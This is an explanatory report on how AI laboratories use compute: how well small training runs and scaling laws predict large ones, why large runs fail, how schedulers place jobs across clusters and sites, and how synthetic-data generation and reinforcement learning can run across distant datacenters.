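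Marin, a project that develops language models in public, now publishes forecasts before its runs start. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of Marin's notes, reports that one forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters, trained with a budget of 10²³ FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a second test, on a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. Marin forecast a loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was lower.

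Even an accurate forecast can be too coarse to choose between recipes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a scaling exponent of about 0.093 for small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. With that exponent, 5% more compute lowers the removable part of the loss by less than half a percent.

*ArchSpace* (2026) used a scaling law fitted to short ladder runs to predict the losses of runs with thirteen times as many tokens per parameter. The predictions were accurate to within about 1%, but all the candidate recipes were also within 1% of the best one, so the errors could be as large as the differences between recipes. The law overestimated every loss, so some of the error would cancel when comparing recipes. Even so, the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score.

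Forecasts from very small models are even less accurate. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to independent sets of runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, mainly because they gave different estimates of the loss that compute cannot remove.

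### When small runs pick the wrong winner

Researchers usually want to know how options rank more than exactly how well each will score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small training runs predict the ranking of text collections at a larger size. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. For every pair of collections, they then checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and each run used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. None of eight methods of extrapolating scaling laws did better for the same compute.

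How well small models predicted the winner depended heavily on the benchmark. Tiny models were enough on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only runs close to the full target size did better than trivial guesses. Measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer often worked better than counting correct answers, because that probability can rise long before the model starts to choose correctly. With such measures, 0.01% of the compute was enough to predict the winner with more than 80% accuracy on several benchmarks, including two on programming.

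Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same models to find out which benchmarks suit small experiments. They define *signal* as the largest gap between any two models' scores and *noise* as how much one model's score varies over its last few saved versions, both relative to the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether a ranking would hold at 1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither measure did so alone. Noise can easily hide a real improvement. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, a 1-billion-parameter model's scores ranged over 1.7 percentage points within its last 30 saved versions. Averaging the scores of several versions makes the comparison more reliable without extra training.

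Bad tuning causes other wrong answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web collection, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slightly higher learning rate reversed the result. They explain this with an approximation for how a single update changes the loss on a validation text:

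Δℓ ≈ −η (g_v · g) + ½ η² (gᵀHg)

Here η is the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, g_v the gradient on the validation text, and H the curvature of the validation loss. The first term is larger when training on the data moves the model in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The second grows with the square of the learning rate and can outweigh the first, so at ordinary learning rates the ranking partly depends on how well the chosen rate suits each dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small models at a rate at least 30 times lower than usual. A model learns little at this rate, but the resulting ranking of 23 data recipes had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from individually tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

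Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness when they fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 random combinations of settings per model size, but they got a rough one with 64 and an accurate one with 256. Even 256 runs at 4 million parameters use less than half a percent of the compute of one run at 1 billion. They then tested whether a transformer's normalisation steps should go before or after its main operations, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the accepted answer with 1,535 small runs, which together used less compute than five runs at 1 billion parameters.

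Their method works only for changes to the model. When the training data change, two models can have the same loss but different abilities, so researchers have to use benchmarks, which are noisier than loss. Small experiments on data therefore need more care than small experiments on architecture. DataDecide's target of 1 billion parameters is also tiny by commercial standards, and no public study has trained dozens of frontier-sized models to check whether the rankings hold at that scale.

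### Gains that change with size

Better tuning cannot help if the value of an idea really depends on scale. Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers. The best were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW, at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. However, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the advantage persists when researchers scale the learning rate and weight decay properly. Some of the decline may therefore be another tuning error, because the usual rule for weight decay suits AdamW and can be far from optimal for its rivals.

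Gundlach and colleagues studied efficiency gains that grow with scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, in models of up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they attribute a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency to the innovations they reviewed. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and from a better rule for balancing model size against data. The extrapolation goes far beyond the scale of the experiments, and more thorough tuning might have narrowed the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

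A single small comparison would have made the transformer look like a useful but modest improvement. A ladder of experiments at increasing sizes would have been more informative, since the transformer's advantage was already growing between the smallest and largest models in the study. Small experiments are even less informative about how to balance model size and data. OpenAI's 2020 rule and the "Chinchilla" rule that replaced it in 2022 are about equally efficient at the model sizes OpenAI used to derive its rule, and they diverge only in larger models.

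Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven H100-hours. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. They argue that much of it went into making large runs possible, for example by keeping gradients from exploding, and that benefit doesn't show up in a run of seven chip-hours.

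### What small runs cannot reproduce

Large runs fail in ways that small ones rarely do. A *loss spike* is a sudden jump in the training loss, and a bad one can force engineers to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Marin had many more spikes with a 32-billion-parameter model than with its 8-billion-parameter one, using much the same recipe. The 32-billion model also had more spikes than Marin's trials at 70 billion, so size alone doesn't predict them. Spikes can also come late. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the vast majority of spikes in the developers' previous model fell in the first 40% of training, but only 52% did in the most similar new model. A test that stopped there would have missed the rest.

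Mixture-of-experts models have further problems with routing. Reflection found that the balance between experts can become unstable in large models, particularly late in training. It solved this by gradually shrinking the corrections to the router. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports "dead experts" that stopped working properly even though the router still sent them tokens, so the usual monitoring missed them.

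Small runs can still help engineers notice such faults. In Bergsma and colleagues' *Scaling with Collapse* (2026), the loss curves of a well-scaled family of models lie on top of one another after rescaling. If a large run departs from the shared curve, something has probably gone wrong.

Hardware failures depend more on the number of chips than on the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day for the whole job. At the same rate, a single server would be interrupted less than once a year, so a ten-hour ablation on it would hardly ever be affected. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that the first failure on 100,000 GPUs would come within half an hour, even if each network link lasts five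 years on average.

Chips can also produce wrong numbers without raising an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its results at 100,000. That was a doubling within a single run, whereas Marin's pretraining forecast covered a 300-fold increase and went from small models to a large one. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve that levels off and one that keeps rising both fitted the measured scores well, so a good fit alone doesn't show how much further training would help. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law exists for arbitrary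 tasks. Developers nevertheless run reinforcement learning on a far larger scale than in these studies. Beam's main run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or 7 million GPU-hours.

Pretraining experiments give researchers some information about how models will perform after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss consistently did better after this later stage.

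Some abilities hardly show up in small models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), scores improved smoothly with scale on only 18 of 46 tasks. On some of the others, they stayed flat and then jumped, or fell. Long agent tasks are especially difficult to study with small models. If a weak model repairs a program once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one success, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from.

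Researchers therefore have to start from a strong model. They can reuse it for many experiments without retraining it, but each experiment needs enough chips to hold it. At 10 bytes per parameter, training all of Beam would take about 52 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, not counting activations or the chips that generate rollouts. That is fewer than the 72 chips in one modern rack, so experiments on a strong model can be far smaller than the run that produced it.

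### De-risking runs

OpenAI did "a number of very large de-risking runs" for GPT-4.5, according to a staff discussion that Lockwood transcribes in *GPT 4.5*. Other developers get part of the same benefit from their ladders of smaller models. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee used two smaller models to check the recipe, data pipeline and infrastructure for its largest one, and also released both as products.

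A test of hardware and networking can be short. Five days on 65,000 chips would use only 4% of the chip time of a 125-day run on the same chips. But the test must run on all the chips at once, over the network that the final run will use, so a laboratory can't replace it with trials at several smaller sites.

Finding rare faults takes time as well as chips. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers investigated a crash that occurred once in hundreds or thousands of steps. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* traces it to a bug in the sum function of PyTorch, a widely used software library. A 100-step test has only about a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 steps.

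Developers therefore keep fixing problems in the final run after it has started. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that the team saw obvious loss spikes during training, found a few extreme activations in the last layers, and added a limit on those activations partway through. OpenAI kept improving its software throughout the GPT-4.5 run, and fixing a few early problems made training much faster.

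## How do laboratories place many separate jobs across clusters and sites?

A laboratory usually has more experiments waiting than free chips. A program called a *scheduler* decides which experiments run, when and where. Researchers submit each job with the number and type of chips it needs, and the scheduler starts the job once enough suitable chips are free.

Suppose a laboratory has 4,000 free chips at each of two sites, East and West. Its queue holds 500 ablations that need 8 chips each, two trial runs that need 2,000 each, and one training run that needs 6,000. The ablations would exactly fill East, and the trial runs would exactly fill West. Even if all 8,000 chips were still free, the training run could start only if it could span both sites.

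A job that needs more than 4,000 chips can't start on 4,000 and add the rest later, because its chips work in lockstep. The scheduler has to allocate all of them at once, which engineers call *gang scheduling*.

*Fragmentation* means that chips are free but no waiting job can use them. Suppose three waiting jobs need 2,500 chips each, or 7,500 in total. East and West have 8,000 free chips between them, but each site has room for only one of the jobs, so 3,000 chips stay idle. Small jobs can fill such gaps. As long as 8-chip ablations are waiting, at most 7 chips have to stay idle at either site.

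The same thing happens inside a cluster when a job needs all eight chips in a server and the free chips are scattered across servers in ones and twos. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) compares a new scheduler for this problem with six others. One of the six puts each part of a job on the server whose free chips most closely match its needs, which leaves emptier servers available for bigger jobs. Another regularly recalculates the best arrangement of all running jobs.

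### Priorities, interruptions and restarts

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduling rules on two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Each group of researchers has a quota, a maximum number of GPUs. The scheduler takes jobs in order of priority, which depends on the project's allocation and the job's time in the queue, among other things. After a job has run for two hours, the scheduler may *preempt* it, or stop it to make room for a higher-priority job. No job may run for more than seven days at a stretch.

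A preempted job restarts from its last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Large jobs on these clusters typically save one every hour, so an interruption loses about half an hour of work on average. This often wastes less chip time than waiting for jobs to finish. Suppose the jobs on 6,000 chips finish at an even rate over ten hours, and the scheduler keeps each chip idle until the last one is free. Waiting wastes 30,000 chip-hours, or $60,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Stopping all the jobs at once wastes about 3,000 chip-hours, plus the time they take to restart.

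Preemption helps only if the site has enough chips in total for the job. If East has 4,000 free chips and another 4,000 busy with low-priority work, the scheduler can clear 2,000 of the busy ones and start the 6,000-chip run. If East has only 4,000 chips in all, the run can't fit there.

Large jobs also lose more time to failures. For a long, high-priority run, Kokolis and colleagues approximate the share of time that goes to useful training as:

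E ≈ [1 − N r (u + Δ/2)] / (1 + w/Δ)

Here N is the number of servers, r is the number of failures per server per day, u is the time to restart, Δ is the time between checkpoints, and w is the time to save one, with all times in days. The numerator accounts for the time lost to each failure, and the denominator accounts for the time spent saving checkpoints. The best interval between checkpoints is about √(2w/(N r)).

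On Meta's larger cluster, r was 0.0065 failures per server per day. At that rate, a 6,000-chip run on 750 servers would fail about every five hours. If restarting and saving take 5 minutes each, the run should save every 54 minutes and would spend about 82% of its time on useful training. A 1,000-chip run would spend 92% of its time on useful training.

Faster saving closes most of that gap. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters, reports that checkpointing became 3.6 to 58.7 times faster after engineers let training continue while the system wrote each checkpoint. If saving took half a minute, the 6,000-chip run would reach 93%.

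One job's failures can also interrupt other jobs. A 1,024-GPU job on Meta's clusters failed and went back into the queue 35 times, and its restarts preempted other jobs 548 times. On the larger cluster, 16% of the work lost to hardware failures came from jobs that the scheduler had preempted to restart failed ones.

### A few jobs use most of the chip-time

The Shanghai study covers six months of 2023 on two clusters, Seren and Kalos, which together had 4,704 A100 GPUs. The laboratory was developing models with 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. The median job lasted two minutes, because most jobs were evaluations of partly trained models.

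More recent records show a similar pattern. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) analyses a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s. A single project used the cluster in early 2025 to adapt two open models of about 70 billion parameters to medicine.

| Cluster | Kind of job | Share of jobs | Share of chip-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos, 2023 | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Kalos, 2023 | Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
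| Meta's larger cluster, 2023–24 | Less than one server | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| Meta's larger cluster, 2023–24 | 256 or more GPUs | Under 10% | Over 66% |
| SAKURAONE, 2025 | One server | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| SAKURAONE, 2025 | 17 or more servers | 3.3% | 73.3% |

These jobs are large only compared with the rest of the queue, so they don't show that research needs huge clusters. Seventeen of SAKURAONE's servers hold 136 GPUs, fewer than two of today's 72-chip racks. On Meta's clusters, jobs of about 4,000 GPUs took 12% of the GPU time, so most of the rest went to jobs that would fit at East or West. "Pretraining" also doesn't necessarily mean the final run of a released model. At Shanghai it covered many attempts at models of several sizes.

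The records leave out the largest runs. Meta had separate clusters of 24,000 GPUs for its biggest models, and a cluster of 800 chips can't run a job that needs 6,000, so its records can't include one. All of these clusters are also much smaller than a leading laboratory's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.7 million. *BootSeer* (2025) describes another production cluster that received more than 28,000 jobs in one week, which together requested over 700,000 GPUs. The average was only about 25 GPUs per job, but that doesn't show how much time the largest jobs took.

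### Waiting, failing and sitting idle

At the Shanghai laboratory, evaluation jobs waited longest, even though they typically needed fewer than four GPUs. The laboratory had reserved most of its chips for pretraining, and researchers submitted evaluations in large batches with low priority. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) found that bursts of this kind accounted for most long waits on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Jobs that asked for few processor cores tended to wait less there.

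Waiting times depend on a laboratory's rules and habits as well as on the shortage of chips. A second site could run much of the evaluation queue, since each job needs little more than a copy of the model and the test questions.

Hardware and infrastructure faults also affect few jobs but a large share of chip-time. On Meta's larger cluster, hardware faults affected 0.2% of jobs but 18.7% of GPU time, although checkpoints preserved most of that work. At Shanghai, infrastructure faults caused 11% of failures, but those jobs had used 82% of the GPU time of all failed jobs. Most of the other failures came from mistakes in scripts and settings, which tend to stop a job within minutes.

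On SAKURAONE, failed jobs took 0.3% of the GPU time, while jobs that researchers cancelled took 73.5%. The cancelled work wasn't necessarily useless, because researchers set a generous limit on training steps, watched the loss, and stopped when further training seemed pointless. They also cancelled some jobs by hand because of hardware faults, so the 0.3% figure understates the effect of those faults.

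A scheduler can assign nearly every GPU and still leave many of them mostly idle. On SAKURAONE, the median job on 17 to 32 servers kept its GPUs busy 98.4% of the time, but the median for single-server jobs was 23.4%. Many of the small jobs prepared data or ran evaluations, and spent much of their time using CPUs or storage. One coding evaluation at Shanghai spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19% testing the programs the model had written, with the GPU idle. Moving those steps to other machines let the laboratory finish a set of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast.

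Whether a chip is busy is also a weaker measure than MFU, which compares its rate of useful arithmetic with its peak rate. When Konishi and colleagues ran a standard training benchmark on SAKURAONE, the chips reached 36% to 41% of their peak arithmetic rate. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) also distinguishes a GPU with no program loaded from one that has a program loaded but is doing nothing. A GPU with an idle program draws more power than one with no program, and such pauses often follow data transfers or communication between chips.

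### How Meta assigns jobs to regions

Until a few years ago, Meta's engineers chose a region for their data and had to run their jobs there. In the most overloaded region, high-priority jobs wanted 2.63 times as many GPUs as it had. Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MAST*, describe the global scheduler that replaced this arrangement. It handles tens of thousands of training workloads a day across tens of regions, in four steps:

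1. **Placing data in advance.** Once a day, a program called Tetris works out where to store each dataset and which ones to copy to other regions. It tries to balance the demand for GPUs and storage, and copies the most popular datasets widely.
2. **Ranking one global queue.** Each team has a quota and a priority level. Among jobs of equal priority, those that have waited longer, or whose teams have used less, go first. Work beyond a team's quota drops to the lowest level.
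3. **Comparing regions.** In every region that has the right data and chips, a regional scheduler looks for a place for the job and scores it. Places that require no preemption score highest. Otherwise the scheduler prefers to stop a few low-priority jobs, and to spare those that have only just started.
4. **Starting the job.** The region with the best score takes the job. Setting it up takes two and a half minutes at the median, and can take ten minutes or more for a very large language model.

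In the example, both East and West have room for the ablations, and MAST would choose between them for each job, but neither has room for the 6,000-chip run. MAST keeps all parts of a workload in one region because, according to Choudhury and colleagues, splitting them between regions would make performance unacceptable.

With MAST, the highest ratio of demand to supply in any region fell from 2.63 to 0.98 for high-priority jobs. Jobs held 98% of the GPUs on average. Low-priority experiments ran on whatever GPUs more urgent work left free, but they were interrupted often, about once per workload on average. The median GPU workload used 16 GPUs and the 99th percentile was 128, although the largest, a pretraining run, used tens of thousands.

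Sharing one queue helped jobs start on time. In a simulation based on eight hours of real jobs, Choudhury and colleagues tried a simpler method that sent each job to the region with the lowest demand relative to supply and left it to wait there. During busy hours, up to half of the high-priority workloads missed their start-time targets. With MAST, the miss rate for all workloads stayed below 1.3%, because a job in the global queue can go wherever chips become free first. Under the simpler method, a job already assigned to West has to wait even if East empties.

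### What ties a job to a site

Meta stores exabytes of data, and its training jobs must read their input from the region where they run because GPUs are too expensive to leave idle. Tetris therefore moves hundreds of petabytes between regions every day, and its extra copies increase storage by 75% to 125%. In return, fewer than one workload in a thousand usually has to wait for its data.

Much of that data is records such as user activity, which grow daily. Text for language models is far more compact. At 4 bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 would take up 60 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in 80 minutes. A laboratory can keep a copy at every site and update it occasionally. Video collections can be much larger, which makes it harder to run jobs away from the site where the data is stored.

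A job that moves has to take its checkpoint with it. At 10 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint for a 500-billion-parameter model is 5 terabytes, which takes about seven minutes to transfer over the same link. That delay is tolerable for a job that moves once a day but inconvenient for a short evaluation.

Engineers tune training software for a particular kind of chip, so a job can move to a cluster with a different kind only if someone has already ported the software. An ablation should also run on the same kind of chip as its baseline, so that small differences in arithmetic don't look like an effect of the training recipe.

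Mixed chips also cause problems within a single job, because the fastest have to wait for the slowest. According to Tom's Hardware, this is partly why SpaceX decided to rent its Colossus 1 cluster to Anthropic. The mix made the cluster inefficient for training, but the cluster suited serving, which doesn't need tight synchronisation. Ablations that each run on a few identical chips would also avoid the problem.

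For security reasons, a laboratory may not want its most valuable models or confidential data at a site that another company runs. This restriction leaves fewer sites where a job can run, even when other sites have the chips and data it needs.

Waiting for chips slows researchers down, because many experiments depend on the result of the previous one. A researcher who runs ten-hour ablations back to back can finish about 17 in a week. If each run first waits five hours for a chip, the number falls to 11, even though the laboratory uses no fewer chips overall. It may therefore be better to run a job on a slower chip that is free now than to wait until tonight for a faster one.

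### Anthropic's chips and suppliers

Unlike Meta, which owns its regions, Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing capacity, from companies that use different chips. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company's filing for its stock market listing describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that decides which workloads run on which chips and with which cloud provider. It covers Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Anthropic says the layer took "years of significant investment" to build.

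The public description doesn't explain how the layer weighs cost against speed, or how much work can move from one chip to another without changes. In an earlier statement, which listed Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA chips but not AMD's, Anthropic wrote that it matches workloads to the chips best suited to them. This doesn't mean that any job can run on any chip. If an experiment performs well only on TPUs, idle GPUs are of no use to it until someone adapts the software.

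Moving jobs between suppliers is not evidence that a single training run spans them. The same caution applies to Microsoft's "superfactory" and to Project Rainier, which Anthropic describes as a compute cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips in several American datacenters.

Besides improving efficiency, the arrangement makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, and the filing warns that they could put their own needs first. If one did, Anthropic could move work to another supplier because its software already runs on several kinds of chip. But the company has to keep that software working and fast on every platform, and each new generation of chips adds to the work.

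### Research in the quiet hours

Laboratories need enough chips to serve customers at the busiest part of the day, which leaves some spare at night. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *AI's compute wars*. The company has also capped customers' usage at peak times. The article doesn't specify which training jobs are rescheduled or whether whole clusters switch between training and serving customers.

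Lending idle serving chips to research probably brings a worthwhile but limited gain. Downing puts serving at no more than about a third of Anthropic's compute costs. Suppose a company sets aside a third of its chips for serving, and demand averages three quarters of its peak. A quarter of those chips' time is then spare. Lending all of it to research would give research another twelfth of the fleet's total chip-hours, increasing the chip-hours available for research by an eighth.

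Chips spread over a dozen serving locations are useful for research mainly when the jobs are small. Eight-chip ablations and evaluations can start in the evening, when serving chips become free, and stop in the morning with little loss. A 6,000-chip run could in principle pause every day too, but it would finish much later, and all 6,000 chips would have to be free at the same time at one site.

### What pooling is worth

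The case for combining sites into one pool is strong for small jobs, because moving them costs little compared with leaving chips idle. *Sailor* (2025) notes that cloud companies charge substantial fees for sending data between regions. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte, however, moving a 5-terabyte checkpoint costs $100, while a 6,000-chip run costs $12,000 an hour. Jobs that repeatedly read huge datasets are the exception, and for these Meta paid in advance for extra copies of the data.

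The cost of supporting several kinds of chip is harder to estimate, because most of it is engineers' time. Supporting them makes more sense for a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a quarter than for one with a few thousand GPUs. A small laboratory might do better to buy one kind of chip and accept longer queues.

Pooling helps large jobs only indirectly, by letting the scheduler move smaller jobs out of their way. If East has 8,000 chips, the scheduler can send its ablations to West to make room for a 6,000-chip run. If each site has only 4,000 chips, the run won't fit at either, even with a perfect scheduler, free data transfer and identical chips. The laboratory then has to shrink the run to 4,000 chips and wait about 50% longer for the result, build a bigger site, or find a way to train across both.

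## Can synthetic data and reinforcement learning run at distant sites?

Some jobs that use thousands of chips can run across East and West without a new training method, because most of the chips never exchange data with one another. Generating synthetic data is the simplest case. Each copy of the model writes text from its own prompts, so a copy at East needs nothing from a copy at West.

The output is also tiny compared with the computation needed to produce it. Generating one trillion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 23 days on 1,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. At 4 bytes per token, the text is 4 terabytes, which a link of 25 gigabits per second carries in about 21 minutes. The job does 50 billion FLOP for every byte it sends, over 30 times as many as the 1-billion-parameter ablation described earlier.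 If the model rewrites existing documents, the laboratory must also send the originals to the site, which roughly doubles the traffic but still leaves it negligible. Each site also needs a copy of the model, which the laboratory sends only once.

### A data pipeline, stage by stage

A synthetic-data pipeline starts with prompts, such as mathematics problems or web pages to rephrase, which one site can prepare and send out as a list. Programming tasks take more work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, on the coding company's latest model, describes asking an agent to delete a feature from a codebase with many tests, without breaking the rest of the code. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it succeeded. The agent, the codebase and the machine that runs the tests should be close together, but different codebases can go to different sites. Composer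 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

Generation can run at any site with enough chips for one copy of the model. The next stages remove bad output. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect prepared data for a 106-billion-parameter model. To find mathematics problems that were too easy, the company had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt each one eight times. It also filtered some of the training text to keep only English and put all tool calls in the same format. This kind of filtering needs little hardware. Doing it where the text was generated avoids sending rejected text to another site, but text is so compact that the saving hardly matters.

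For mathematics, a program checked the model's final answer against the known one. The program sometimes rejected correct answers, so a 7-billion-parameter model rechecked every answer the program had marked wrong. For code, the team ran up to 15 tests per problem in *sandboxes*, isolated environments where a faulty or malicious program can do no damage. More than 4,000 sandboxes ran at once. Sandboxes mostly need ordinary processors, so a laboratory can put them at a site with few accelerators or rent them from a cloud company.

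Deduplication is the only stage that needs the whole collection, because model copies at East and West may write the same solution. The easiest approach is to gather all 4 terabytes at one site. The sites could instead exchange short fingerprints of their documents. For a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, 16-byte fingerprints would total only 16 gigabytes. These would catch exact duplicates, but near-duplicates need longer fingerprints.

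### Traffic in a reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating text, but the text has to come back and change the model that writes it. Each step has four parts:

1. Copies of the model produce rollouts, usually several for each task.
2. A program or another model scores them.
3. A separate group of chips, the *trainer*, uses the scored rollouts to update the model's parameters, which engineers also call its weights.
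4. The trainer sends the new weights to the copies.

In INTELLECT-3, a rollout's influence on the update depended on its *advantage*, its score minus the average score of all rollouts for the same task. If all 16 rollouts for a task succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rollouts don't affect the update. Systems therefore discard these groups and generate more, which further increases the copies' share of the work.

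Rollouts contain much less data than the model's weights. INTELLECT-3 used 256 tasks per step, 16 rollouts per task and at most 65,536 tokens per rollout. If every rollout reached the limit, a step would produce 268 million tokens, or 1.1 gigabytes, which a 25-gigabit link carries in a third of a second. The model's 106 billion parameters take up 212 gigabytes at 2 bytes each and need 68 seconds on the same link. A trillion-parameter model at 1 byte per parameter is a terabyte, which takes more than five minutes. The trainer produces a new version of the weights after every step.

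Mixture-of-experts models are an exception. Small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains can send the same token to different experts. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor dealt with this in its previous model by recording which experts handled each token in every expert layer, so that the trainer could use the same ones. For a model that chooses eight experts in each of 60 layers, at 2 bytes per choice, that record would take 960 bytes per token before compression, 240 times as much as the token itself. A full-length INTELLECT-3 step would then return 257 gigabytes, about as much data as the weights sent out. But rollouts finish at different times, which spreads this traffic over the whole step.

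The weights need to cross the long link only once per site. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, with a 9-billion-parameter model. The trainer used 16 GPUs in one datacenter, and 8 GPUs in another generated rollouts. Each machine had a 200-gigabit connection to the other datacenter. When every copy of the model fetched its own weights from the trainer, each rollout GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a 68-second step. When one copy fetched the weights and passed them to the others locally, its GPUs waited 2.5 seconds, the other rollout GPUs waited 0.45 seconds, and the step took 60 seconds. ByteDance uses the TensorHub system in production.

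Slow software can cause delays comparable to those from a slow link. *Laminar* (2025) reports that converting one 4-gigabyte piece of a 32-billion-parameter model's weights for storage took about 8 seconds, and moving it over an ordinary datacenter network took another 10 to 20.

### Sending only what changed

The trainer doesn't have to send all the weights every time, because most of the copies' stored values don't change in a given step. Reinforcement learning uses learning rates around 0.000001, and with a common optimiser each weight changes by roughly the learning rate at each step. The trainer keeps the weights at high precision, but the copies usually store them as 16-bit numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, the possible values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, which is 60 times the size of the change, so only about one weight in 60 moves to a new stored value in a given step. The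 small changes add up in the trainer's precise copy until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. Pretraining, with learning rates around 0.0001, would change most of the stored values at every step.

Measurements agree with this estimate. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that one step changed between 1% and 3% of the stored weights in models of 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, sending only the changes cut the transfer from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes. The copies still rebuild the weights exactly, so this compression cannot reduce the model's quality.

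Ruan and colleagues then trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with the trainer in the United States and the rollouts in Canada, over a link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. Their system produced 2.4 to 9.5 times as many tokens per second as one that sent all the weights. Its throughput was within 1.3% to 8.9% of their estimate for a single datacenter, which they calculated by substituting fast transfer times into the measured runs. Spreading four rollout GPUs over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, instead of keeping all four in Canada, lowered throughput by 13.7%.

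Larger models give similar savings, although most of the figures come from companies that sell the service:

- Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average change of 22 gigabytes for a full checkpoint of 1.1 terabytes. That would take 7 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. Over 50 steps, traffic between regions fell by about 94%, since the system still sends a complete copy from time to time.
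- Baseten, which hosts models for other companies, compressed the difference between two versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from 769 gigabytes to 1.7.
- *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that transfers over the public internet shrank more than 100-fold with no effect on training.

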